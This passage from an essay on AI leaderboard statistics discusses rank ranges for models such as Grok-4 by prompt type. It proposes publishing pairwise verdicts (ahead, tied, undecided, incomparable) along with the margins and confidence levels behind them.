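Reporting results separately by prompt type helps to distinguish the two cases. Avelar Menendez and colleagues ranked ten models on Arena votes, excluding ties. On prompts tagged only for specificity, Grok-4 had a range of 1–1, so it was significantly ahead of all nine others. On prompts tagged only for problem solving, its range was 6–10, so five models were significantly ahead of it. Those five are incomparable with Grok-4 for a buyer who has no weights for the two kinds of prompt. They appear to be ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-Max, Gemma-3 and Claude Sonnet 4, though readers have to infer this from the counts in the published ranges. The 95% guarantee applies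 to each range separately, so some of the many ranges across all the categories may well be wrong.

### What to print

A leaderboard can keep its scores, raw ranks and rank ranges, but it should also publish a verdict for every pair of models. With 45 models, the verdicts could be a file of 990 lines, or a page where a reader picks two models and sees how they compare.

| Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|
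| Ahead | The joint interval for the difference lies entirely above zero |
| Tied | The interval lies entirely within a margin set in advance |
| Undecided | Neither of these is true |
| Incomparable | One model is ahead on one criterion and behind on another |

With a margin of 5 points, A is ahead of C and the other two pairs are undecided. If more votes narrowed the interval for A minus B to between −2 and 3, the verdict would be a tie. An interval from 1 to 3 would qualify as both "ahead" and "tied", so the leaderboard should state which label it uses in that case.

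With several criteria, the leaderboard should publish these verdicts for each criterion before combining them. If each model leads on at least one criterion, the pair is incomparable overall, even if another criterion is undecided. If no leads conflict but some criterion is undecided, the overall verdict should also be "undecided", because more data could reveal a conflict. Otherwise, a model that dominates the other is ahead overall.

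The file should also state the margin, the confidence level, whether that level covers one model or the whole list, and whether it allows for repeated looks at the data. Readers should also know whether the intervals account for new questions, new subjects or only more votes of the same kind. If the leaderboard also prints tiers, it should name the rule that produced them and link each boundary to the pairs it leaves undecided.
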